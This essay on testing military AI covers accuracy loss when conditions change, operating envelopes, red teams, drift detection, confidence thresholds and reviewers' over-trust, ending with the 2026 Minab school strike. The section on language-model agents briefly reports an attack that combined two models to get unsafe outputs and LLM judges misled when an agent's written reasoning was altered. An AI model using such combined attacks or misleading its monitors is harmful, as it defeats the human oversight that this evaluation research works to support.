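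Selection makes large failures look more common than they are. Simpson chose his example to illustrate a problem, and a recogniser that lost two points with a new sensor would not have illustrated it. Journalists also prefer to report a fall from 70 to 30 percent over one from 70 to 67. Researchers who build benchmarks have a good reason to choose hard tests, because a test that every model passes is of little use for comparing them. Suppose 20 algorithms move to a new theatre, where 15 lose 5 points of accuracy and five lose 50. If only the five large losses become public, the average loss appears to be 50 points when it is about 16.

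Armed forces and companies have the opposite incentive, so they announce the results of their best tools and quietly drop the worst, as the Maven team presumably did with most of its 1,500 algorithms. Researchers who propose a new method usually report conditions in which it beats the old ones. War adds to this bias because there is often no record of the targets an algorithm missed. The attacker may also be unable or unwilling to check what a missile hit.

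Reported falls in accuracy are probably larger than the typical fall, and the accuracy that armed forces claim for systems in use is probably higher than the real one. These two biases affect different figures, so a staff officer cannot assume that they cancel out. A cautious officer might use the published failures as examples of what could go wrong, and discount a supplier's success rate unless the supplier also says how many systems it tried and how many it abandoned.

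The Pentagon could reduce much of this uncertainty without making anything public. Whenever a unit takes an algorithm to a new place or fits a new sensor, it could record the algorithm's accuracy before the change, just after it and after any retraining, even if it then stops using the algorithm. Maven alone had reached more than 60 sites by 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Even rough figures from those sites would have given commanders a better idea of how much accuracy is usually lost than the few dramatic cases that became known.

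## Whether an unspecified future use can be tested in advance

Records of earlier moves to new places would show staff how much accuracy an algorithm usually loses. Testers can produce some of that evidence before a war by deliberately changing the conditions and measuring the effect on accuracy. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. If the place and the enemy are still unknown, nobody can list all the conditions to test, so testers have to choose some and infer from the results how the algorithm will perform under the others.

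### The Lincoln Laboratory method

In 2021, Brown and colleagues described a way of testing for an unspecified future use that starts with the test set. Evaluators list the features that might matter, such as the targets' size, colour and material, the sensor's position and sensitivity, and the background, weather and time of day. They estimate how often each will occur and collect images to match, with help from subject experts and intelligence reports. They also report separate results for subgroups, such as night images, and revise the test set when expectations about the enemy change.

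To keep developers from learning the test, Brown and colleagues prefer a completely new test set for each milestone. Failing that, evaluators can give developers unlabeled images and mark the answers themselves, or take delivery of the model and test it privately. Brown and colleagues would also ask developers to predict their model's score. A large gap between the prediction and the result suggests overfitting, and a developer whose prediction is off by ten points on familiar data cannot be relied on to predict how the model will perform abroad.

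Developers can also simulate a move to a new battlefield by holding back a whole category of data for testing instead of a random tenth. With images from five regions, they would train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they had tested on every region. Brown and colleagues mention this technique only in passing, but its score is closer to what a commander wants to know than the score from a random split.

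Next, evaluators disturb the images slightly. Adding random blur or noise shows how well the model works in ordinary weather and with worn sensors. Using a computer to search for the most damaging small change shows how badly the model could perform. Brown and colleagues recommend this search even when nobody expects an enemy to tamper with the images. Altering a stored recording is easier than altering the real scene, but altering the scene gives better evidence. In Brown and colleagues' audio example, evaluators can add noise to a recording or have a person repeat the phrase in a noisy room. For a drone, the better test would be to fly it in fog as well as add fog to photographs.

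Larger shifts, such as a sensor or threat absent from the training images, require new data. Brown and colleagues would let evaluators accept lower accuracy on data that differ greatly from the training data. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it could be a serious mistake in a sensitive use, because civilians in an unfamiliar town are at least as much at risk as those in a familiar one. It would be safer to keep the pass mark and restrict where soldiers may use the model.

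Evaluators then plot accuracy against the size of the change. Suppose a classifier scores 95 percent when visibility is 10 kilometres, 93 percent at 5 kilometres, 88 percent at 2 and 71 percent at 1. A commander who needs 85 percent can use it down to 2 kilometres and can reasonably estimate its accuracy at 3. The curve does not cover visibility below 1 kilometre. In a real example, the average accuracy of Shaya's radar networks fell steadily as the test angle moved away from the nearest training angle.

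Each curve covers one kind of change, so separate curves for haze and angle don't show how accurate the algorithm is in haze at a steep angle. Brown and colleagues print their curves only as illustrations and report no case in which such a curve correctly forecast accuracy in a later operation.

### What a clean record shows when the use changes

If an army has used a system safely for years, reliability engineers treat that record as evidence about how the system performs under that particular pattern of use. A faulty program fails only when an input triggers the fault, so the same software can fail often for one user and rarely for another. John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, called the pattern an operational profile, meaning a list of what users do with a program and how often.

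The first Ariane 5 rocket showed how a change in profile can make reliable software fail. Its engineers reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, but nobody had tested it on Ariane 5's flight path. In June 1996 the new rocket built up horizontal speed faster than the old one, and a number grew too large for the space the programmers had given it. The guidance computers shut down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. The earlier flights had been good evidence that the software was reliable, but only on Ariane 4's flight path.

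Part of a record can survive a change. A system's overall failure rate is the sum, over all conditions, of how common each condition is multiplied by the failure rate in it:

failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

The overall failure rate is a sum with one term for each condition, which is that condition's share of all uses multiplied by its failure rate. A new operation changes the shares. If no condition becomes more than k times as common as before, no term can grow more than k-fold, so the new overall failure rate is at most k times the old one.

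Suppose a classifier has checked 3,000 civilian vehicles, 5 percent of them in towns, without a false alarm. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate in that mix is below about 0.1 percent. If half of the vehicles in the next operation are in towns, that share is ten times as large as before, so the limit also rises tenfold, to about 1 percent. Staff can calculate this without separate results for towns, but they have to assume that the new towns resemble the old ones. If the next operation includes a condition that never occurred before, such as snow, no finite multiplier applies and the record sets no limit.

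Even if nothing changes, a record without failures supports less confidence than people tend to expect. In 1993 the reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered an observer who knows only that a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. The observer should put the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing at about t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance is 91 percent for the next 100 hours but only 50 percent for the next 1,000. Other evidence, such as a proof that a certain fault cannot occur, can justify more confidence.

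### An operating envelope, worked through

Staff therefore need a statement of the conditions a system's past record covers before they can use that record. A system's operating envelope is the conditions in which it has been shown to work. Suppose a program on a drone proposes military vehicles as targets and an officer approves each strike. The table compares the program's tests with a planned operation.

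| Condition | What testers covered | Planned operation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | Summer and winter, but not spring | January | Tested |
| Sensor angle | 30 to 60 degrees below the horizon | 45 degrees | Tested |
| Target types | Tanks and trucks, but not missile launchers | Trucks | Tested |
| Enemy equipment | Vehicles without camouflage nets | Nets on some trucks | Untested |
| Civilian presence | Open country in both seasons, towns only in summer | A town | Untested in winter |

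A planner who checked each row separately might notice only the nets, and miss that the testers have flown in winter and over towns but never over a town in winter. Suppose the false-alarm rate was 1 percent in open country in summer, 2 percent in open country in winter and 3 percent in towns in summer. The rate in a snowy town would be 6 percent if snow doubled the rate everywhere, or 4 percent if it added one percentage point everywhere. But the three measured rates can't rule out a rate of 20 percent, because snow on parked delivery vans might hide the details that distinguish them from army trucks.

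The staff could fly the drone over a friendly town in snow. If the program raised 15 false alarms on 300 civilian vehicles, the false-alarm rate would be 5 percent, with a confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 percent. The friendly town's vans may differ from those in the target town, but that is a smaller gap in the evidence than having no test in snow. If there is no time for the flight, the commander can authorise the program only on the open roads outside the town, or use its output in the town as a lead for analysts but not as a basis for strikes.

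The nets should be handled differently because they will probably make the program miss trucks, which endangers civilians less than false alarms do. A commander might therefore accept the program without testing it on nets, as long as nobody takes a lack of alerts to mean that the town is free of enemy trucks.

Testing every combination is unrealistic even for this short list. Three seasons, three ranges of angle, three target types, two states of enemy equipment and two levels of civilian presence make 108 combinations, of which the testers have covered six. At 300 trials each, the full set would take 32,400 trials. Software testers often run fewer tests by choosing combinations so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. Here that would take nine combinations, or 2,700 trials. This works if failures come from one or two conditions at a time, but it can miss a failure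 that occurs only when snow, a steep angle and a missile launcher coincide.

Developers of driverless cars use a similar list, called an operational design domain. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, recommend adapting it for military use but expect the adaptation to be hard. Engineers can describe weather, road types and speeds fairly well beforehand, whereas an enemy tries to change the conditions of a battle.

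### Red teams, simulators and exercises

A red team is a group that plays the enemy and tries to make a system fail. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts a DARPA trial in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect a squad of Marines. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach the system undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one walked disguised as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight Marines.

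People given a day to be inventive quickly found this weakness, which thousands more images of people walking would not have revealed. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, suggests giving operators the results of such trials to show them each system's specific weaknesses. He also wants the armed forces to build a library of ambiguous cases, such as a convoy of pickup trucks that either civilians or irregular fighters might drive. Callahan works for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in testing, though his recommendations do not depend on its products.

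Red teams can find failures but can't estimate how common they will be in war. If a team defeats a classifier in 40 of 100 attempts, the failure rate in war need not be 40 percent, because the team chose attempts likely to make the classifier fail and the enemy may choose others. A red team that finds no failures may have lacked imagination or knowledge of the enemy's equipment.

Testers can use simulators to try thousands of combinations cheaply, including ones too dangerous to stage. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors shared, validated models of terrain, friendly forces and enemy threats, so that each program does not build its own. Simulated scenarios can also be used to test software that proposes plans. Callahan describes a project by Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies that tested language models on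 foreign-policy crises written by experts. The models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India. A military planner would want to know about that bias before asking such a model for options.

Simulators are limited as tests because they contain only what their builders put in. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, DARPA's dogfighting program easily beat a human pilot in a digital simulation. The simulation gave the software its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft has to work out from its sensors. When DARPA moved the work to a modified F-16, its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The project did fly AI against a human pilot, so the simulation was useful preparation, but the simulated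 victories were poor evidence that the software was ready to fly.

An instrumented wargame comes closer to combat. Troops fight a mock battle on real ground while trackers record every vehicle's position, so evaluators can check each alert against where the vehicles actually were. Unlike the enemy in a fixed test set, the opposing side can also adapt from one day to the next.

Wargames yield few independent trials. One exercise may produce 5,000 detections, but all come from one landscape and one opposing commander. Airliners use satellite navigation, so peacetime rules restrict jamming it, and armies can't include real refugees in an exercise. The troops playing the enemy also can't imitate methods that intelligence officers have not discovered.

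### Agents built on language models

These methods suit a classifier, which receives an image and returns a label. An AI agent is harder to test because it works through many steps, choosing which sources to consult and which tools to use. When the Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence current testing methods can justify for such systems. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them about the system being tested. They concluded that agents weaken all eight.

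Testers normally decide what inputs a system receives. But in one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of ships and chooses which sensors to query. If testers change the weather, the agent may also query different sensors. If the results are then worse, the testers would struggle to tell whether the weather or the agent's choice of sensors was the cause.

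Testers also normally group similar outputs and check a sample from each group. Suppose an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the main attack begins, taking away the unit protecting it. A tester who files both under "unit reassignment" might check only the harmless one. For the same reason, grading only an agent's final answer is not enough, because the answer may look acceptable even though the agent used the wrong tool or took an unsafe step on the way.

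Repeated runs on the same input can differ, and small errors can build up. If each of 30 steps independently had a 98 percent chance of being right, the whole sequence would be right only about 55 percent of the time. This calculation is unreliable for agents because each step affects the next. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, or a later step may repair it.

Test evidence can also become outdated without any software update. The agent at sea keeps notes from one watch to the next and mixes its own inferences with observations. The relieving officer can't tell them apart, and after a month the agent may behave differently from the one that testers examined. Because the version number is the same, nobody has a reason under current practice to test it again.

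Combining tested parts creates further problems. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 percent of the time with either model alone. The experiment didn't involve a command system, but it shows that testing each model's safety separately may not be enough.

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims by defining a limited mission, judging every step of a run, repeating runs to measure how much they vary, and using software to block specified actions before the agent carries them out. Testers can also keep a frozen copy of the tested agent and periodically give it and the agent in service the same inputs to see how far the two have diverged. Some evaluators use another language model to judge an agent's steps, but such judges are unreliable. In one study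 that the paper cites, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent.

The paper analyzes methods and includes no tests of agents. Most of the problems it describes are inferred from how agents and test methods work, many of the remedies come from preprints, and classified programs may already do better. Its practical advice, which does not depend on exact error rates, is that evidence about an agent should have stated conditions under which it expires, and that a named person or office should be responsible for what remains uncertain.

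### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not ban any weapon. In CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Michael Horowitz, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said that most autonomous weapons need approval before development and again before fielding, in addition to the normal testing. Several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them each time. Some categories are exempt, such as systems that defend a base against many missiles at once. The directive also calls for realistic tests that account for an enemy who adapts.

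These reviews examine a weapon, whereas Kuntz wants the secretary to approve each sensitive use in a particular operation. Officials who approve a weapon in one year cannot judge how it will perform in a war that begins five years later. Software that only proposes targets for a person to approve is not an autonomous weapon, so it can avoid the senior review even when the person has only seconds to decide. Whether a system gets that review therefore depends partly on the definition of "autonomous weapons", and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what the term means.

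The Department of Defense's manual for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems took effect on December 9, 2024. Operational testing examines whether troops can accomplish a mission with a system under realistic conditions. Developmental testing takes place earlier, while engineers can still change the design. The department issued a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems in February 2025. That September, the Department of Defense (2025) issued one for autonomous systems, which includes a section on Directive 3000.09.

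### Fewer testers and faster approvals

The military's testing capacity was already weak before the current push for speed. In 2023 the National Academies described earlier military testing as "notoriously under-resourced" and concluded that the Air Force could not successfully adopt AI without much better testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which had written the manual, to 46 people, about half its previous size. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, took the cut as a sign that the Pentagon wanted faster adoption without the rigorous processes it had used since the 1980s. She is a critic of military AI, and a smaller staff does not prove that tests are worse, but the office now has fewer people to examine systems that are harder to test.

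The department also lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. A program office that buys a planning agent therefore has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as passing.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, without announcing it, to envisage future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon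 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. No updated policy appears to have become public by early December.

Responsibility for testing is shifting too. In the summer, Hegseth created an office for unmanned systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) notes that the office can influence testing priorities across the armed services and will try out a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The office is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth wants by October 2027. Rapid testing can still be good testing, but an office responsible for fielding weapons quickly has less reason than an independent one to report bad results.

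An October memorandum on systems that shoot down or disable drones is an example of faster approval, though it does not deal with AI as such. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and use relevant earlier approvals and test data to speed up "comparable decisions". They may give temporary or conditional approval if tests indicate low or manageable risk. After a service completes a weapons safety review of a system, it may repeat the review for the same configuration and "use case" only if a "material change" has introduced a new danger. Officials who refuse a request must document their reasons.

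Repeating a test whose results are still valid wastes time, so the rule is sensible if officials interpret "use case" and "material change" carefully. The memorandum calls for matching the system, the configuration and the use. But all three could stay the same when an enemy begins to fly drones of a new shape, and an official might then reuse old results, believing that nothing relevant has changed. If the armed forces extended the rule to target-recognition software, they would need something like the envelope table to decide which decisions are comparable.

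NATO faces the same problem with less power over testing, because its members buy and test most of their own weapons. Callahan reports that NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 aims to strengthen a network for testing and validation, and that its innovation accelerator includes test centres. Reliability is one of NATO's six principles of responsible use, and the 2021 wording commits the alliance to testing within "explicit, well-defined use cases", almost the same phrase as the Pentagon's. Shared test centres could at least expose an algorithm to more kinds of terrain and equipment than one country has, but they would not show how it will perform in a use that nobody has defined yet.

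### The condition that nobody listed

Sceptics can object that all these methods test only conditions that somebody thought of, and that the decisive condition is often one nobody anticipated. The engineers in the DARPA trial had no reason to photograph Marines under a cardboard box, yet a box could defeat their system. Ten times as much testing of the listed conditions would mostly have increased confidence in the system without revealing this weakness.

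Defenders of testing can reply that an authorisation could permit only the tested conditions, so it would not have to name every danger. If Patriot's authorisation had covered only use with the frequent moves that its designers expected, the crew at Dhahran would have had to restart the system or get permission to leave it running for 100 hours, even if nobody knew about the timing error.

This works if the authorisation mentions the relevant condition and someone can observe it. Soldiers can count hours and read a sensor angle. But the Marines would have met every condition in an authorisation that covered season, angle, target type, equipment and civilian presence but not how people move. The people who write the conditions have the same limited imagination as the people who design the tests. They can partly make up for it by limiting the area, the duration and the number of attacks, since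 those limits reduce the harm from an unforeseen error whatever its cause.

Excluding some conditions from an algorithm's authorised use also has a military disadvantage. If the enemy learns that US forces may use an algorithm only in clear air, it may be able to prevent that use by burning tyres along a road. Forces that keep to the authorisation will then avoid errors they could not predict, but they will need another way to stop the enemy's tanks.

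## Whether monitoring and human review catch the errors in time

Testers cannot test for a condition that nobody listed, so armed forces also count on noticing an algorithm's errors while they use it. The Pentagon's plan to field AI early depends heavily on this, as do commanders who rely on an adjustable threshold or a human reviewer. These safeguards work only if someone discovers a wrong output before it leads to an attack, or at least before the next attack.

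### Noticing that conditions have changed

Drift is shift that develops over time as the world changes. Businesses have dealt with it for years, and Kuntz wants the armed forces to borrow their methods. Some companies measure how much new inputs differ from the training data. Others measure the effect on accuracy to decide when to retrain, and still others replace their oldest data with new examples at a set rate.

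Software can detect a change in the inputs without knowing the right answers. Developers store a set of images from the tests, and the software regularly compares recent images with them. It raises an alarm if the difference is so large that chance alone would rarely produce it. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because any two photographs differ in many ways that don't matter. In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton got their best results by running both sets of images through an already trained classifier and comparing its outputs.

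The simplest form of monitoring is to track how often the algorithm raises an alert. Suppose it labelled 13.5 percent of vehicles as targets in tests, but in a new sector it labels 19 percent on average. Staff would need to observe about 330 vehicles to have an 80 percent chance of recognising the rise as more than luck. By then the algorithm would have raised about 63 alerts, and a unit that fires within minutes of each alert would have acted on most of them.

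Staff can make the detector more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. If it checks 20 measurements every hour, and each check has a 1 percent chance of setting off an alarm when nothing has changed, staff will get about five false alarms a day and may soon stop reading them.

Even when a warning reflects a real change, it doesn't show how accurate the algorithm now is. Leaves may set off the alarm even though the algorithm relies on engine heat and is as accurate as before. It is more dangerous when accuracy falls without a warning. If a friendly army starts to drive the same tanks as the enemy, the images look the same as before, so no alarm sounds even though many of the algorithm's alerts are now for allies.

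A drop in detections and a rise in false alarms can also offset each other, leaving the number of alerts unchanged. For example, an algorithm might detect 90 of 100 targets in tests and raise 45 false alarms among 900 other vehicles, for a total of 135 alerts. If it detects only 60 targets in the new sector but raises 75 false alarms, the total is still 135. Staff who monitor only the number of alerts would not notice that the share of correct alerts had fallen from 67 to 44 percent.

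Researchers have tried to estimate a classifier's accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled images. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that starts with labelled images from the old setting. If the classifier labels 90 percent of them correctly, developers find the confidence level that 90 percent of those images exceed. If 75 percent of the new images exceed the same level, they predict an accuracy of 75 percent. In the paper's experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But the paper also proves that no such method can work without assumptions about how the new setting differs from the old one, and this one fails if the classifier makes more mistakes without becoming less confident.

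Checking a random sample is a more reliable way to find out. If soldiers on the ground identify 100 randomly chosen vehicles, and the algorithm was right about 70 of them, its accuracy is probably between 60 and 78 percent. The sample has to include vehicles that raised no alert, or the soldiers will learn nothing about missed targets. They could do this in an afternoon in a friendly town, but they usually can't do it behind enemy lines, where most of the alerts will be.

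### Waiting for the truth about targets

After a strike, an attacker may see only a burned-out vehicle from the air and may not be able to tell who was inside or whether the algorithm had identified the vehicle correctly. An online shop, by contrast, learns within days whether its algorithm correctly predicted what a customer would buy.

The first official account of a strike can also be wrong. American officials said that a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 had destroyed a vehicle full of bombs, but The New York Times found that it had killed ten members of one family. The newspaper also reported that the military had concealed a 2019 bombing in Syria that killed dozens of civilians. Although neither case shows a fault in a recognition algorithm, both show how wrong labels could enter a training set. If an analyst had recorded the Kabul car as a correctly identified car bomb, an algorithm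 trained on that record would have learned from a false example.

The Pentagon's review of the first American strikes that an official publicly linked to Maven was similarly delayed. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said machine learning had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. People on the ground reported up to three civilian deaths. In its review, released quietly much later, the Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty. By then, Maven's developers had probably changed the software.

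When a force can establish what it hit in only some of its strikes, its true accuracy remains uncertain. Suppose it carries out 100 strikes and later establishes what it hit in 40 of them, and 34 of those hit real targets. Staff might report an accuracy of 85 percent. But if they know nothing about the other 60, the true figure could be anywhere from 34 to 94 percent. The 40 known cases are unlikely to be typical, because a strike in open desert is easier to examine than one in a crowded town, and a family with access to a journalist is more likely to be heard.

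Missed targets are even harder to count. If an algorithm overlooks a missile launcher, no attack follows and nobody has a reason to inspect the spot. The launcher may reveal itself later by firing, or it may just drive away.

### Retraining in the field

Kuntz wants the commander of a small unit on a fast-changing battlefield to be able to tell when an algorithm's accuracy has fallen too low. The unit would then build a new set of examples on the spot and train a better algorithm on it. She accepts that this would take new equipment and new methods of analysis, but thinks it may be the only way to keep up. She also wants fighting units, as part of their regular duties, to judge whether an algorithm suits a mission, rather than leave this entirely to outside testers.

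Soldiers at the front see the new camouflage first, but they rarely have the correct answers they need to retrain the algorithm. If they use the algorithm's own approved alerts as new examples, they may strengthen its mistakes. Kuntz describes this problem, called feedback loop bias, with the example of a search engine. People who share a view click on a website that agrees with it, the engine moves the site up the list, and more people click on it. A targeting algorithm that learned from approved alerts would get many more examples of the trucks it already recognised and none of the trucks it missed.

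Somebody also has to test every retrained version. If ten units retrain separately, the army has ten versions, each with less test evidence than the original.

Ukraine has more footage for this than any army before it. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had gathered two million hours of footage since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day. The footage shows real equipment under real camouflage, but someone must still label it.

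Public accounts rarely include how often Ukrainian developers retrain their recognition models, so the evidence on speed comes from a few episodes. The Maven team retrained its software overnight to find the Russian column near Kyiv. Russian jamming took several weeks to ruin the accuracy of Excalibur shells, which contain no machine learning. Developers had evidently not solved the problem of camouflage after four years of war, despite having a great deal of video. Matviyuk, the weapon maker who thinks automatic targeting works best against an army in the open, told Air Force Times that it lets his company capture "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. His figure was a rough estimate, not a test result.

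Retraining may be the quickest part of updating an algorithm. Suppose an enemy changes its camouflage every six weeks. The unit takes ten days to notice that the algorithm is doing worse, seven to collect and label new images, one to retrain and three to test the result. Soldiers therefore use an outdated algorithm for 21 of every 42 days. If it is right 80 percent of the time when current and 40 percent when outdated, its average accuracy is 60 percent. Faster computers could cut the retraining from a day to an hour, but the algorithm would still be outdated for about 20 days. Noticing the change in three days instead of ten would reduce that to 14 days, even if retraining still took a day.

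### Raising the confidence threshold

A commander who suspects that conditions have changed but has no time to retrain the algorithm can raise the algorithm's confidence threshold, which Kuntz calls "dialable". Policymakers and commanders could also lower the threshold, though not too far, where they are sure that everyone and everything present is military. Each algorithm would come with a description stating its standard threshold and when a commander on the scene may change it.

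The dial works only if the algorithm is well calibrated. Testers check this by grouping its outputs by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. If only 60 percent of the alerts with a confidence of about 0.8 are real targets, the developers can correct the scores. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled images. This lowers an overconfident model's confidence scores but keeps its alerts in the same order.

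This invented example uses one algorithm with a standard threshold of 0.5. To keep the comparison simple, the algorithm raises the same number of alerts in each band in both places.

| Confidence of the alert | Right in familiar conditions | Right in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 36 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 64 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Above 0.9 | 95 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| All alerts | 195 of 240 (81%) | 62 of 240 (26%) |

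In familiar conditions, a commander who raises the threshold to 0.9 cuts the wrong alerts from 45 to 5 and loses 100 real targets. That is a large loss, but it may be well worth accepting near a school.

In the new conditions, the same adjustment cuts the wrong alerts from 178 to 70, almost entirely because it cuts the total from 240 to 100. If the commander had picked 100 of the 240 alerts at random, about 74 would have been wrong. Seven in ten of the remaining alerts still point at something that is not a target, and all of them appear on the screen with a confidence above 0.9. The Air Force's missile recogniser performed roughly like this, as it was right about a quarter of the time and 90 percent confident.

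Correcting the scores would show the operator the problem, since an alert scored 0.9 would now read 0.3. But it would not help much in choosing between alerts, because the scores would still barely separate correct alerts from false ones. The correction also requires labelled images from the new conditions. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared several ways of producing confidence scores and found that all of them became less reliable as the data moved further from the training data. Good calibration on familiar data was a poor guide to calibration after a shift. Combining several separately trained models held up best, and five were often enough, so developers can reduce the problem but not remove it.

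The dial is still useful in cases like Kuntz's school-visit example, where the risk to civilians changes but the vehicles and the camera stay the same. It does little to correct for unfamiliar conditions. A commander who raises the threshold in those conditions and then feels free to attack may be worse off than one who knows they have no dial.

### People as the last check

When the Pentagon's critics worry about wrong identifications, officials usually answer that a person makes the final decision. How much this protects against errors depends on how likely that person is to reject a wrong identification.

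Several experiments suggest that many people are not wary of machines. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues reported that all 26 volunteers in a mock fire like the one Kuntz describes followed the robot guide, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Evidently, seeing a machine fail does not always make people wary of it.

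*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a more military task. Volunteers saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, identified it, and decided whether a drone should fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed with the participants, they usually changed their identification, and their accuracy fell substantially. They were not soldiers and nobody could die, so a trained crew may behave differently, but the task was short and uncertain, like many decisions in the field.

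Some knowledge of AI may not stop people from relying on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice slightly. People who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers are similar, a brief introductory course could make some of them worse reviewers.

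People can also miss problems when a machine fails to warn them. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, some participants had a computer that warned them of most events on their instruments but missed a few. They noticed about 59 percent of the events it missed, whereas participants without the computer noticed 97 percent. Both groups could see the instruments, but those with the computer had come to treat the lack of a warning as a sign that all was well.

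Kuntz also describes user bias, the habit of accepting an algorithm's result when it fits one's expectations and rejecting it when it does not. She cites American judges who were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants. The crew of the *Vincennes* made a comparable mistake when it disregarded what the ship's system showed about the airliner. A reviewer who expects to find enemy trucks in a village may therefore approve false alarms and doubt a correct finding that no trucks are there.

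Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A better algorithm still results in fewer missed errors. If 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and reviewers miss 30 percent of the errors, three get through, compared with 35 if 500 are wrong and reviewers miss 7 percent. But an official who had tested the reviewers only on a list with 500 errors would expect them to miss 7 percent of the 10 errors, which is fewer than one.

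Time limits make errors harder to catch. Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits* cites reports that some Israeli soldiers in Gaza had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. In 20 seconds, a reviewer can check that a label matches a picture, but probably can't find a second source that contradicts the label. Reviewing the whole list would take one person about 206 hours at that speed and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes per target. An army could supply those 6,000 hours with enough trained reviewers.

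Kuntz points out that a crew facing a hypersonic missile may have to trust the algorithm because any real review would take longer than the missile's flight. She instead wants crews to study the algorithm's assumptions before and after exercises, and wants every screen to show when a result came from an algorithm. Some evidence also suggests that people defer less to a tool when they see its result together with an account of its strengths and weaknesses. These measures are sensible, but a crew that knows an algorithm's general weaknesses may still not recognise when one of them is affecting the current result.

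Shoker and Dorsey argue that evaluators should test the model together with its data, screens and operators, the chain of command, and the speed of the operation. AI companies mostly test their models in calm, static conditions, which indicate little about how a tired officer will judge the two-hundredth target of a shift.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and calls it the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

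Other counts differ. The news outlet Drop Site counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). A United Nations mission used the Minab prosecutor's count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*. Early figures were higher. Livingstone gave at least 168 in March, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gave at least 175.

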